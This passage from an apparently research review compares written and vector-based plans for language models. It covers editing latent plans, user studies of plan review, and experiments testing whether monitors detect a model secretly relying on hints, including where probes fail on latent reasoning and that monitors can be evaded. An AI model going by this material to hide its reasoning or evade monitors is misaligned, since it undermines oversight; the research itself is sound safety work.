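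In another test, the researcher encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. Each English vector was closer to its Spanish partner than any two unrelated sentences were to each other, and the small difference between the two vectors was nearly the same for every pair. Adding the average difference to an English vector made it almost identical to the Spanish one but did not change the decoded text. This is useful for translation, but it also shows an inspector that two different vectors can decode to the same sentence. An LCM might still continue differently from each vector, for instance after an idiom such as "I'm a bit blue", which means something else when translated word for word.

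These were small, informal tests. The word swaps used a few very short strings, and a language model wrote the 300 sentence pairs. The researcher tried only one pair of languages and gave no success rates. The results show that such edits are possible, but not how often they would work on a 25-word sentence full of names.

A demonstration with a different text autoencoder shows how a successful edit can have side effects. Its developer took a sentence saying that edits in the vector space are precise and coherent and combine naturally, and added a direction for questions. The output was "how can we make precise changes to the latent space's text output?" The edit produced a question, as intended, but removed the claims about coherence and combining, although the developer described the method as leaving the other meaning intact.

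### Directions with labels

An editor needs to know which direction to add. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, can supply candidates. If each direction in the dictionary, called a feature, stands for one recognisable idea, a person can read the labels and remove the feature they don't want.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, edited embeddings from E5, a sentence encoder used in search. Their sparse autoencoder has 12,288 features, of which each sentence uses 32. GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature after reading the sentences that activated it most strongly. In one example, the query was "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." When they set the feature labelled "Industrial Safety" to zero, the top search result fell to ninth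 place and sentences about rule changes moved up. This was the intended effect, but it is only one example, and E5 has no decoder that could turn the edited vector back into text to check what else it lost.

The edits probably removed other information too, because Shin and Kim build the edited vector from the 32 features alone, and these account for about 93% of the variance in the original vectors. Every edit therefore discards the other 7%. Subtracting only the unwanted feature from the original vector would avoid this.

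Feature labels can mislead too. One feature responds to the name "Ajax" whether it means the football club, the warship or the Greek hero. Removing it from a plan about the football club would also damage any mention of the warship or the hero.

Pochinkov and Darmawan, in *SONAR SAEs*, trained a dictionary of 131,072 features for SONAR itself, with 64 active per sentence. To check the labels, they had a language model describe each feature from its ten most strongly activating sentences. They then gave the same model twelve sentences, eight random and four that activated the feature strongly, and asked which matched the description. A label such as "mentions Ajax" would pass easily, because few random sentences mention anything called Ajax. The test checks whether features can be read, but it doesn't involve decoding a vector after removing a feature, so it doesn't show whether editing works.

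A related test is whether text decoded from an edited vector reflects the edit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes combining hidden states as in word analogies such as king − man + woman = queen. A program that translated the combined states into text mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. So a person could often confirm by decoding that a direction edit had moved the vector to the right place, but not that the model would act on the change.

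### Decoding, editing and re-encoding

With this method, the editor doesn't have to search for directions, but re-encoding can change more than the word the editor corrects. Suppose a plan vector represents the sentence about Ilse Brandt buying the mill for 4,250 euros, but the decoder outputs 4,750. The editor has no reason to doubt the price, so they change only the surname, from "Brandt" to "Brandl", and encode the sentence. The wrong price, which had been only in the decoded text, is now in the plan.

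The general case follows from the earlier formula x̂ = E(s) + r, where s is the decoded sentence and r is whatever s does not account for. If s′ is the edited sentence, replacing the plan with the new vector gives

x′ = E(s′) = x̂ + [E(s′) − E(s)] − r.

The term in square brackets is the edit. The last term is an unrequested change, and it can be larger than the edit when the two sentences differ by one digit. To avoid it, the editor can add only the difference between the two encoded sentences:

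x″ = x̂ + [E(s′) − E(s)] = E(s′) + r.

In the Brandt example, s and s′ both contain the figure 4,750, so the difference between them contains the change of surname and little else. Adding that difference protects the rest of the plan, so x″ keeps whatever x̂ held about 4,250, but it also keeps r, which the editor still can't read. Replacing the whole plan removes r and makes the plan checkable, so it is the better choice if the operator suspects that r is only prediction error.

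The size of the unrequested change depends on the text. The sentences in the four-day project apparently came back word for word. In *SPARTA*, SONAR's round trip on 790 short questions and instructions about images scored 72 on BLEU and 88 on ROUGE-L, so a fair amount of wording changed without any edit. A tester can measure the effect of this change by running a null edit, which means decoding the plan, encoding it again unchanged and letting the model continue. Any effect beyond normal variation between runs comes from the round trip. Hwang and colleagues' comparison of models with and without re-encoding suggests that the effect can be modest.

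### Editing a description of a model's hidden state

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested what a model writes after such an edit. They trained pairs of language models in which a verbalizer turns a hidden state into a few paragraphs of description and a reconstructor turns a description back into a hidden state. Each pair does for hidden states roughly what SONAR's decoder and encoder do for sentence embeddings.

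They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already on course to end the second line with that word. The team then edited the plan:

1. They changed every related word in the description: "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
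2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and took the difference.
3. They scaled the difference and added it to the hidden state at the end of the first line, and nowhere else.

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. The edit succeeded in about half the attempts, and some successes were messy, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The team suggests that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstructor may produce it imperfectly. The last two problems should be smaller for an LCM, where the whole plan is one vector, but SONAR has its own encoding errors.

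The team added a difference to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Their reconstructors recover 60 to 80% of the variance in hidden states, so replacement would have discarded the rest.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used the same kind of edit to make Qwen3-1.7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, check its work less often. Vitenko took one solution to a competition problem and found 35 points where the next paragraph began with a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". At each point, the verbalizer's description ended with a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and averaged the 35 differences into one direction. A program then added this direction at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems.

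On 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, the model generated 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On 500 harder problems, it generated 31.3% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell by 3.05 points, more than the two-point loss Vitenko had set in advance as acceptable. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested.

The edit had its intended effect, with two side effects. It removed useful checks along with useless ones. Even in the solution that supplied the direction, one of the doubts had exposed a real error, an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. When the push was at full strength, the model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the hard problems, although nothing in the edited text mentioned language.

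A second edit failed altogether. Vitenko changed the descriptions to make the opposite prediction, that the model would now double-check its work, and built a direction from that. This direction did not add paragraphs of doubt, although subtracting the first direction did. Someone reading the edited descriptions would have expected both methods to work, so this is the clearest case of an edit whose result the editor could not have predicted from its wording. The reconstructor may partly explain the failure, since Vitenko's small version recovered 63% of the variance on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning.

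### Changing the words of a written plan

When someone edits a written plan, the model may or may not follow the new words. Researchers at Google tested this before today's chat models existed. In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022) trained summarization models to write a plan made of questions with short answers, called a blueprint, and then the summary. For an article about a car, a blueprint might contain "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford".

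In one example, the model had to explain the difference between two breeds of bulldog. A user replaced a question about other extinct breeds with "What was the Old English Bulldog bred for?" and the answer "Fighting in public arenas". The new summary included this fact and dropped the sentence about the other breeds. In another example, a user deleted all but the first two of a series of questions about Hinduism. The new summary was the first sentence of the original, word for word.

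Narayan and colleagues also tested automatic edits at scale. A program deleted every question in the plan that the source documents could not answer, and the model wrote a new summary from what remained. The table gives results for their "iterative" model, which plans and writes one sentence at a time. A separate model judged whether the sources supported each sentence of the summary, and human raters checked how much of the plan was missing from the summary.

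| Summaries of | Supported sentences: before / after filtering | Overlap with a reference summary (ROUGE): before / after | Plan items missing from the summary: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web documents, to answer a search query | 84.8% / 85.5% | 56.5 / 56.3 | 5.0% / 4.9% |
| Web pages, as a Wikipedia introduction | 64.4% / 66.6% | 39.5 / 38.8 | 2.8% / 3.6% |
| Transcripts of television episodes | 20.8% / 24.1% | 29.9 / 28.1 | 12.0% / 14.2% |

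Filtering helped a little everywhere but reduced overlap with the reference somewhat, and only the gain for Wikipedia introductions was clearly significant. The last column, which matters more for editing, shows that the model followed a plan altered by a program about as well as its own, including 86 to 96% of the items.

The raters scored how much of each summary went beyond its plan, on a scale from 1 to 3, but did not check whether the content of deleted questions disappeared from the summary. For television episodes, the score rose from 1.53 to 1.89 after filtering. Some rise is natural when a plan gets shorter, but the transcript was still in the model's input, so the model may also have put some of the deleted material back. Deleting an item from a written plan does not forbid the model from including it in the summary.

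Editing readable text may also have no effect on the summary. Another of the team's models wrote a list of answers, then the summary, and produced the matching questions in a separate step. A user could read those questions, but changing one would not change the summary because the summary did not depend on them. On television transcripts, raters found 63% of this model's plan items missing from its summaries.

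Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Blueprint*, built a web page for these models where people could delete questions from the plan or type their own. They trained a version whose plans contain only questions, because users can't be expected to know the answers. In their example about why the sky is blue, a person deleted the first answer in the plan, which was wrong. An automatic filter would probably have kept it because it appeared in the source documents. They left a quantitative evaluation of human edits for future work. Such an evaluation would need to separate how well people correct plans from whether the model's output follows the corrections.

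### Recent tests of written plans

Newer models also use question plans. *Writing Like the Best* (2025) has a language model turn an example text into a list of questions and then rewrite the questions for a new topic, which amounts to editing a whole plan at once. But most recent work measures whether a text follows the model's own plan, which is only indirect evidence of whether editing a plan has the intended effect.

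*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) compares each generated chapter of a book with its written plan. Plan-following was highest in the first chapter, at 73.1%, and gradually fell over the course of the book to a level that the paper describes as too low for reliable book-length writing. If the model follows edited items as often as others, about a quarter of changes to the first chapter's plan will not show up in the text, and a larger share will fail in later chapters. The first chapter may score higher partly because the system derives its plan directly from the plan for the whole book.

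Scoring outlines and texts separately also does not show whether a change to the plan has the intended effect. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (2026) scores seven systems this way, rating both outlines and texts against the source text. This helps identify which stage is weak, but a system could score well on both while ignoring its outline.

A local edit can also make a plan contradict itself. If a user changes the villain from Voltar to Luthor in the first item of an outline but the fifth item still reads "Voltar escapes", the outline gives the model two names for the same villain. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) points out that in outline-based story writing, early inconsistencies spread to later steps, and that rigid outlines make complex revisions hard without extensive rewriting. A search for "Voltar" would find the leftover mention,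 which would be harder to find in a list of vectors.

In the best editing tests, each edit has one correct result. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks where a fixed rule turns a written intermediate structure, such as a rubric or a checklist, into the final decision. Suppose a rubric has three items worth one point each and the model has given a student's answer 1 out of 3. If the researchers change one item from "not met" to "met", the grade has to become 2. Any other grade means the model did not rely on the rubric. The edits include corrections of wrong structures and counterfactual changes. Counterfactual changes are harder for the model to follow because the original input still supports the old decision.

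*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's written reasoning. It replaces one step with a contradictory one, has the agent regenerate all later steps, and compares the final answers. If the answer doesn't change, the agent may have ignored the altered step, or it may have noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step. The regenerated steps can help distinguish these cases, because a correction in the text would be visible. A latent model could also correct an edited vector, but a reader would have to decode every later vector to notice.

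### Comparing the two kinds of plan

| | Vector plan | Written plan |
|---|---|---|
| The requested change appears | In most of a few short SONAR strings; in about half of the attempts to change a rhyme through a hidden state | In 86 to 96% of items in filtered blueprints; probably less in long texts |
| Nothing else changes | Not reliably: every "dog" became "cat", and a reasoning model switched into Chinese | The plan itself changes only where the editor types; the model may add material from its other inputs |
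| The editor can predict the result | Poorly: one of two opposite edits to a description had no effect | Fairly well in single examples; untested at scale |

The figures in the first row are not directly comparable. Keeping most of a plan that a program has shortened is easier than ending a poem with a different word. The blueprint models also trained on thousands of plans, whereas Claude had no training with edited hidden states. An LCM trained to write from plan concepts might follow edited concepts much more than half the time.

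The gap in the second row is harder to close with training. A text edit leaves the other words of the plan unchanged, so its side effects appear only in the finished text. A vector edit can have side effects there too, but it can also change other content in the plan itself, because all of a sentence's content shares the same 1,024 numbers.

A direct comparison of text and vector edits would take fairly little work. Researchers could take the one-sentence paragraph descriptions from the LCM experiment, change one name in each, and give the result to a token model as text and to the planning LCM as a SONAR vector. Both models would also write from the unedited plan, and the LCM would write from a decoded and re-encoded copy of its own predicted plan. Before each run, an editor would write down what should change and what should not. If text edits worked 70% of the time and vector edits 50%,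 about 95 edits of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

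## Studies of people reading and correcting written plans

Editing tests measure what a model does after someone changes its plan, but not whether people can notice a fault in a plan and correct it. User studies suggest that people often miss faults, and that their corrections sometimes make a good plan worse.

Most of these studies involve agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a booking service or a spreadsheet. An agent's plan lists actions rather than the contents of a text, but as with an outline, the reader has to find what is wrong or missing before the model goes ahead.

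### Reviewing an agent's plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants worked through six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent wrote a plan with numbered steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment. About half the participants could edit, add, delete or split steps before the agent started, and the rest had to accept the plan. Within each half, some could also check and correct every action as the agent worked. Three of the six plans were flawed from the start.

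Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome, and the researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5. The table covers the two groups in which the agent ran without help, so these groups differ only in whether people could edit the plan.

| Task | Plan grade: as generated / after editing | Trusted the plan (no-editing group) | Correct results: no editing / editing |
|---|---|---|---|
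| Two currency exchanges | 2.0 / 2.3 | 89% | 0% / 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 / 2.9 | 79% | 78% / 66% |
| Television repair booking | 3.0 / 2.7 | 90% | 44% / 36% |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 / 4.3 | 94% | 95% / 75% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 / 4.6 | 87% | 98% / 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 / 4.7 | 81% | 6% / 3% |

On average, 86% of the no-editing group trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the good ones, so their trust hardly depended on plan quality.

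The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The agent performs only one action per main step, but its plan put both exchanges into one main step, so it always missed one. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, and splitting the step would have fixed the plan, but only 10% of those who could edit the plan got the right result.

The other tasks are less clear, because a plan's grade did not always predict the outcome. The credit card plan got 3 out of 5, but the agent still succeeded 78% of the time, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. The trip plan got full marks, but the agent nearly always failed, often because it chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When people could check each action, success on that task rose from 6% to 23%. Over the whole study, the agent got the wrong result in 235 of 717 cases with a top-graded plan, or about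 one in three. A current model would probably fail much less often.

Editing significantly lowered the grades of all three good plans and of the repair plan, and significantly improved only the currency plan. It raised the success rate by 10 points on the currency task and lowered it by 20 on the alarm task. If every flawed plan responded to editing like the currency plan and every good plan like the alarm plan, editing would help overall only if more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. As models get better at planning, the risk of damaging a good plan matters more.

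The study's design may have caused some of the damage, since participants had an editor in front of them and earned a small bonus for every good plan, which may have encouraged needless changes. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they used the delete button more than the add and split buttons combined. Editing also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plan without making their trust more accurate.

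### Noticing a wrong step

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, planted errors in plans for writing tasks, which are closer to outlines. Their 214 participants received source material along with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. After a warm-up, they reviewed four six-step plans:

- The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step.
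- The plan for rewriting council minutes lacked a necessary step.
- The plan for a news summary had irrelevant steps.
- The plan for a persuasive essay had no planted error.

Each draft followed its plan, including any errors. Participants then wrote feedback, and the team checked whether they had identified the planted error or, if the plan was sound, had correctly found none. Participants were right less often about plans with errors than about sound ones. Each error appeared in a different task, so the results don't show which kind of error is hardest to find.

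The team also tested whether a short exercise would make people check the plan more carefully. One group identified an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another, the what-if group, chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, but the difference was significant only when compared with the what-if group, not the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively, but this result doesn't show that it works better than no exercise.

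The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw scores. It ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order and gives the assumptions group less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback (an odds ratio of 0.45). It also shows people as more accurate on the plans with errors, not less. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had accidentally predicted inaccurate answers. In that case it would support the exercise, but the paper doesn't mention predicting inaccurate answers.

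People may also skip the plan. In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people review a plan and a draft side by side. Four began with the plan, five focused on the draft, and three used the plan only for occasional reference. The exercises made some participants read steps they had skipped.

Studies of reasoning chains, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, offer some further evidence. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omitted steps were the hardest errors to detect, and higher trust was correlated with lower detection (−0.45). This is a problem for outlines, which leave things out by design. Layout also matters. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people correctly judged whether the reasoning was right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with an interactive graph. They found the exact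 wrong step 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the graph.

### Whether corrections improve the result

He, Kim and colleagues (*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, 2026) asked 13 people at an industry research lab to repair plans that could contain errors. Each plan was a graph of subtasks for several agents, and participants could edit it by hand or tell a language model what to change. Ten inspected the plan before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits.

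A model can apply a correction badly even when a person has identified the right one. To measure this without human participants, the team broke plans that were known to work and gave the model instructions for repairing them. On mathematics problems, the repaired plans led to the correct answer 84% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, and about 55% when it rewrote only a selected part without access to the rest. For restoring a missing step, the rates were 86% and 13%. Someone who asks for a change to one part of an outline may therefore get a better result if the model is given the whole outline.

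*Cocoa* (2024) describes a document editor in which a researcher and an agent plan and carry out research together. Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields compared it with a chat assistant. They edited about a third of the plan steps they completed with Cocoa (28 of 86), often after reading the output of an earlier step. One participant, for example, narrowed a search to certain publications and then changed the later steps to match. Participants rated Cocoa easier to steer than the chat assistant (a median of 4 out of 5 against 3) but equally useful. These ratings are opinions and don't show whether the edits were correct.

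Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a planning feature for spreadsheets with 24 people. Each person did two similar tasks, such as making a personal budget and a personal schedule, one with the feature and one without it. The agent asked questions about what the person wanted before writing a plan. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan, and two edited it directly, although 14 praised the option to edit. On average, participants mentioned about nine requirements per task, about four of them in answers to the agent's questions and fewer than one in response to the plan.

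With the planning version, people spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet (1.4 versus 2.2) but took longer overall (10.4 minutes versus 8.8). They preferred this version, though the finished spreadsheets had similar content. Its tutorial was more extensive, which may have influenced their preference. The tasks also had no single right answer, so the results can't establish whether reading a plan helps people catch mistakes. They suggest that an agent can learn more by asking people questions than by waiting for them to edit its plan.

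*Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent whose plan users can edit, and hypothesizes that shared planning should help for reasons such as people's prior knowledge of the task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm used this system on three tasks it sometimes failed, and the study scored whether the person and the agent together got the right result. Users could also step in while the agent worked, so this score alone can't show how much reading the plan helped.

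### Trust and reliance

These studies do not show whether a plausible plan raises trust by itself, because every participant had a plan, both in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju and in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. To measure the plan's effect, researchers would need a comparison group that decided whether to trust the same flawed result without a plan.

Professional programmers report relying on agents more when they have a good plan. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers said well-structured plans let them stop monitoring coding agents, which sometimes ran "for days without interruption". Some had several agents contribute to a plan and used the agents' disagreements to find weak assumptions. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said they put effort into planning to save review and repair work later, and that vague plans led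 agents to misread goals and overlook constraints. These developers can judge a software plan and often test the result, so their accounts are weak evidence about someone approving an outline on an unfamiliar subject.

### Long plans

No controlled study seems to have varied plan length and measured how many errors people find, so the available evidence is indirect. One participant in the study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju called the plans "far, far too detailed", and another found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Kumar and colleagues limited their plans to seven one-sentence steps to make them easy to read and edit, but 14 of the 24 participants still accepted the first version unchanged. A short plan may encourage people to read it, but they may still not check it.

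Fatigue probably makes long plans harder to check. In sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, participants in the study by He, Kim and colleagues checked intermediate results carefully at first but later accepted plausible ones without checking. They had said beforehand that they tended to check language models' output, and they knew that the plans might be wrong, so ordinary users might stop checking sooner.

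A plan for an 80,000-word book would need about 840 sentences at the LCM team's rate of one short sentence per paragraph, or about one for every 95 words. At 15 words each, they would take about an hour to read once, and longer to compare with each other or with sources. Cutting the plan to 50 sentences would make it much easier to read but would leave out most of what an inspector might want to check.

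*Cocoa* recommends matching a plan's length to the task. For brainstorming, some participants wanted to plan one step at a time, because they didn't know the next step until they had the result of the last one. For literature reviews, which are more predictable, they liked having the full plan. Similarly, a writer could approve a short outline of a whole book, then a detailed plan of each chapter just before the model writes it.

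### Sentences decoded from vectors

No published study appears to have had people judge or correct sentences decoded from SONAR or LCM vectors. The closest work is older and used other text autoencoders, which are encoders and decoders trained together to reproduce sentences. In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of autoencoder, with vectors of 100 numbers, on 200,000 sentences from news summaries. They decoded random vectors and asked raters to score the fluency of the resulting sentences from 1 to 5. Raters also compared sentences with their reconstructions and scored how much of the meaning survived. Three people rated each item, with 200 items per model.

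The variational autoencoder produced the most fluent sentences from random vectors. Raters scored a simpler autoencoder's sentences as slightly less fluent, but it was far better at reconstructing its input. A fluent decoded sentence is therefore weak evidence that the decoder has represented the vector faithfully. Raters in the reconstruction test could also compare the output with the original sentence, which the reader of a predicted plan can't do.

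Findings about how people read should mostly carry over to decoded plans, since the reader still gets ordinary sentences. People will probably trust good and bad plans about equally, skip the plan when there is a draft to read, and check less carefully as they tire. Their trust may be even less accurate, because a decoder can turn a poor vector into a fluent sentence. A clearer layout should still help, and so should asking people questions before planning, since that doesn't depend on the form of the plan.

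Detection rates are less likely to carry over to decoded plans. The planted errors in these studies were mostly missing, wrong or unnecessary steps, whereas a decoder tends to replace one name or number with another. Comparisons between plans would also be harder to interpret, because two decoders can produce different sentences from the same vector, whereas two written plans that disagree are themselves different.

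Findings about how people correct written plans should not be applied to sentence-embedding plans without new tests. In the currency task, a person who noticed that one exchange had no step of its own could be sure that the plan lacked that step, because the agent worked from the same words. With a decoded plan, the decoder might have merged or dropped a step that was still in the vector. If the person then added the exchange by shifting the vector, the agent might carry it out twice.

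## Controlled comparisons of monitors that read text and monitors that read vectors

Software can check plans that people would skim or take on trust. To find out whether a monitor does better with text or with vectors, researchers need versions of one model that differ only in which of the two they produce. The closest experiments study reasoning steps in small models rather than document plans in SONAR space. The models solve arithmetic problems or answer multiple-choice questions, working through the intermediate steps either in short lines of text or in a few vectors (latent reasoning).

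Most of these vectors are hidden states that the model feeds back to itself as input. No encoder made them from sentences, and often no decoder exists to turn them into text, so an inspector has less information than in an LCM. The problems also have one right answer, whereas a paragraph can continue in many acceptable ways. The detection scores below are therefore poor estimates of how well a monitor would do on SONAR plans. The test designs apply better to SONAR plans, as does the question of whether readable content in a vector affects what the model does next.

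### Detecting that a model relied on a hint

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, start from the view that latent reasoning is harder for people to monitor because it isn't in natural language. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether it is also harder for software. They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters:

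- One answers immediately, with no reasoning.
- One writes its reasoning steps as text before answering.
- CODI reasons in six vectors. During training, the same network also learns to write the steps out, and a penalty keeps its internal state just before the answer similar in both modes.
- SIM-CoT works like CODI but has an extra decoder, which learns to write out each reasoning step from the corresponding vector.

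The monitors had to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. Each hinted question ended with a remark such as "I think the answer is 1020", and the suggested answer was always correct. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint and a different answer without it. Each monitor was given only the hinted run, so it had to distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that would have reached it without the hint.

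The experiment used correct hints to make the monitor's task hard. With wrong hints, a monitor could check whether the answer matched the hint, because a model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer without being given it.

The original models were unsuitable for the test. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 55.5% to 30.7%, perhaps because its training data contained nothing like the hint. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four versions to exploit hints, which raised their accuracy to between 93% and 100% on problems with hints and barely changed it on problems without them. They saved copies throughout training to test monitors on models that relied on hints to different degrees.

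The comparison included several kinds of monitor. The simplest flagged every answer that matched the hint. Another was Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model prompted to judge the written reasoning without special training. A third was a language model trained on labelled examples to classify the question, the answer and any available reasoning text. The last monitors were probes trained on the model's activations, meaning its internal numbers, at the answer.

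CODI and SIM-CoT do not write out their reasoning, so the text monitors needed their vectors translated into text. One method, the logit lens, passed each vector through the model's output layer and listed the ten most probable tokens. The other used SIM-CoT's decoder.

The table gives AUROC on the kind of data the monitors trained on, then on unfamiliar data. Ferreira and colleagues report the second figure and the change between the two, so the first can be calculated to within about 0.01. Each figure is an average over the saved copies.

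| Model version | Monitor | Mathematics: familiar / unfamiliar | Multiple-choice questions: familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Trained, answer only | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.67 |
| | Probe | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Prompted Qwen3-14B | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| | Trained, reasoning and answer | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| | Probe | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
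| CODI | Trained, answer only | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.64 |
| | Trained, logit lens and answer | 0.89 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.63 |
| | Probe | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained, answer only | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| | Trained, logit lens and answer | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| | Trained, decoder text and answer | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| | Probe | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.53 |

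The rule that flagged every match with the hint scored between 0.56 and 0.74.

The trained monitors that saw only the question, the hint and the answer did surprisingly well, scoring 0.81 or more on familiar mathematics. Since they saw no reasoning, they probably learned which problems the model could not solve by itself. This may also explain some of the other monitors' success.

#### Why written reasoning helped in mathematics

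In mathematics, the written steps often contradicted the answer. For example, one model calculated 80 and then answered 60, the hinted answer. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. A rule that flagged every mismatch would have an AUROC of about (0.79 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.88, the same as the prompted monitor.

The multiple-choice questions produced fewer mismatches, because a model can find plausible support for several options. Mismatches appeared in 26% of the cases of reliance and 7% of the others, which by the same calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.60. Ferreira and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the reasoning in every case of reliance with reasoning from a random question, which forced a mismatch. The trained text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

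A written document plan should help in the same way if it contains details that the text could contradict, such as a price in an entity list, but a bare heading is not specific enough.

#### Turning the vectors into text

The logit lens raised the AUROC for CODI on familiar mathematics from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the score for written reasoning. Its output on these problems often included numbers from the calculation. It did not help on the multiple-choice questions, where it returned words such as "typically", "especially" and "generally".

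In mathematics, SIM-CoT's decoder read the vectors less well than the logit lens did, although training had tied each vector to a written step. On the multiple-choice questions, the decoder produced only a few stock sentences. For a question about where the United States keeps its strategic gold reserve, it wrote several times that "People tend to go to a vacation in a house", though the model correctly answered Fort Knox. A person would at least notice that this decoded text was useless.

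#### Probes and unfamiliar data

The probes were the best monitor in most comparisons. On familiar mathematics they scored 0.90 or 0.91 for all four versions. Ferreira and colleagues found that the probes relied mainly on activations at the answer itself, so these scores don't show that a probe could have raised an alarm earlier, from the reasoning vectors. In a separate test that restricted the monitors to the reasoning, text monitors mostly beat probes on written reasoning in mathematics, while probes did better on latent reasoning. Scores on the multiple-choice questions were generally lower, and probes were somewhat ahead.

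Unfamiliar mathematics problems lowered most scores only a little, but unfamiliar multiple-choice questions about social situations lowered them more. On the social questions, the probe's score fell by 0.17 for CODI and 0.25 for SIM-CoT, but by only 0.05 or 0.06 for the two versions that did not use vectors. Its final score on SIM-CoT was 0.53, almost chance. Text monitors' scores also fell more on the latent versions, but they had started higher there, so most ended about level with the monitors of written reasoning.

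Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their results on familiar data support this, but on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions, the form of reasoning clearly affected how well the probes generalized.

Written reasoning also has the advantage that it can be monitored without labelled examples. Every trained monitor and probe learned from examples that Ferreira and colleagues had labelled by running each question with and without the hint, and the earlier probes on SONAR vectors needed labels too. The prompted monitor had no such training and still scored 0.88 on mathematics. Someone checking a document plan for a problem that nobody anticipated will not have labelled examples. They could still give a written plan to a general language model, but they would have no suitable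 probe for a vector plan.

These results all come from one small model that the researchers trained to misbehave in one way. They did not test training that rewards a model for evading a monitor. They note that such training can make written reasoning misleading and that probes on vectors can also be attacked.

### Latent reasoning with a decoder of its own

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, built FLaRe, a system that resembles an LCM more closely. Its encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers, and its decoder turns the vectors back into steps. A language model learns to generate such vectors from the question alone by refining random noise, much as a diffusion LCM generates its next sentence vector. The same model then answers from the question and the vectors without the decoder, so the decoded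 steps are used only for inspection and for checking answers during training.

Most of the solutions were in a compact notation without explanatory words, such as "9*2=18, 18+3=21". In one comparison, the eight vectors reproduced 98.5% of these solutions exactly, but only 43.8% of solutions written as ordinary sentences. A similar encoder might therefore preserve a document plan better as a bare list of facts than as full sentences, although nobody seems to have tested this with SONAR.

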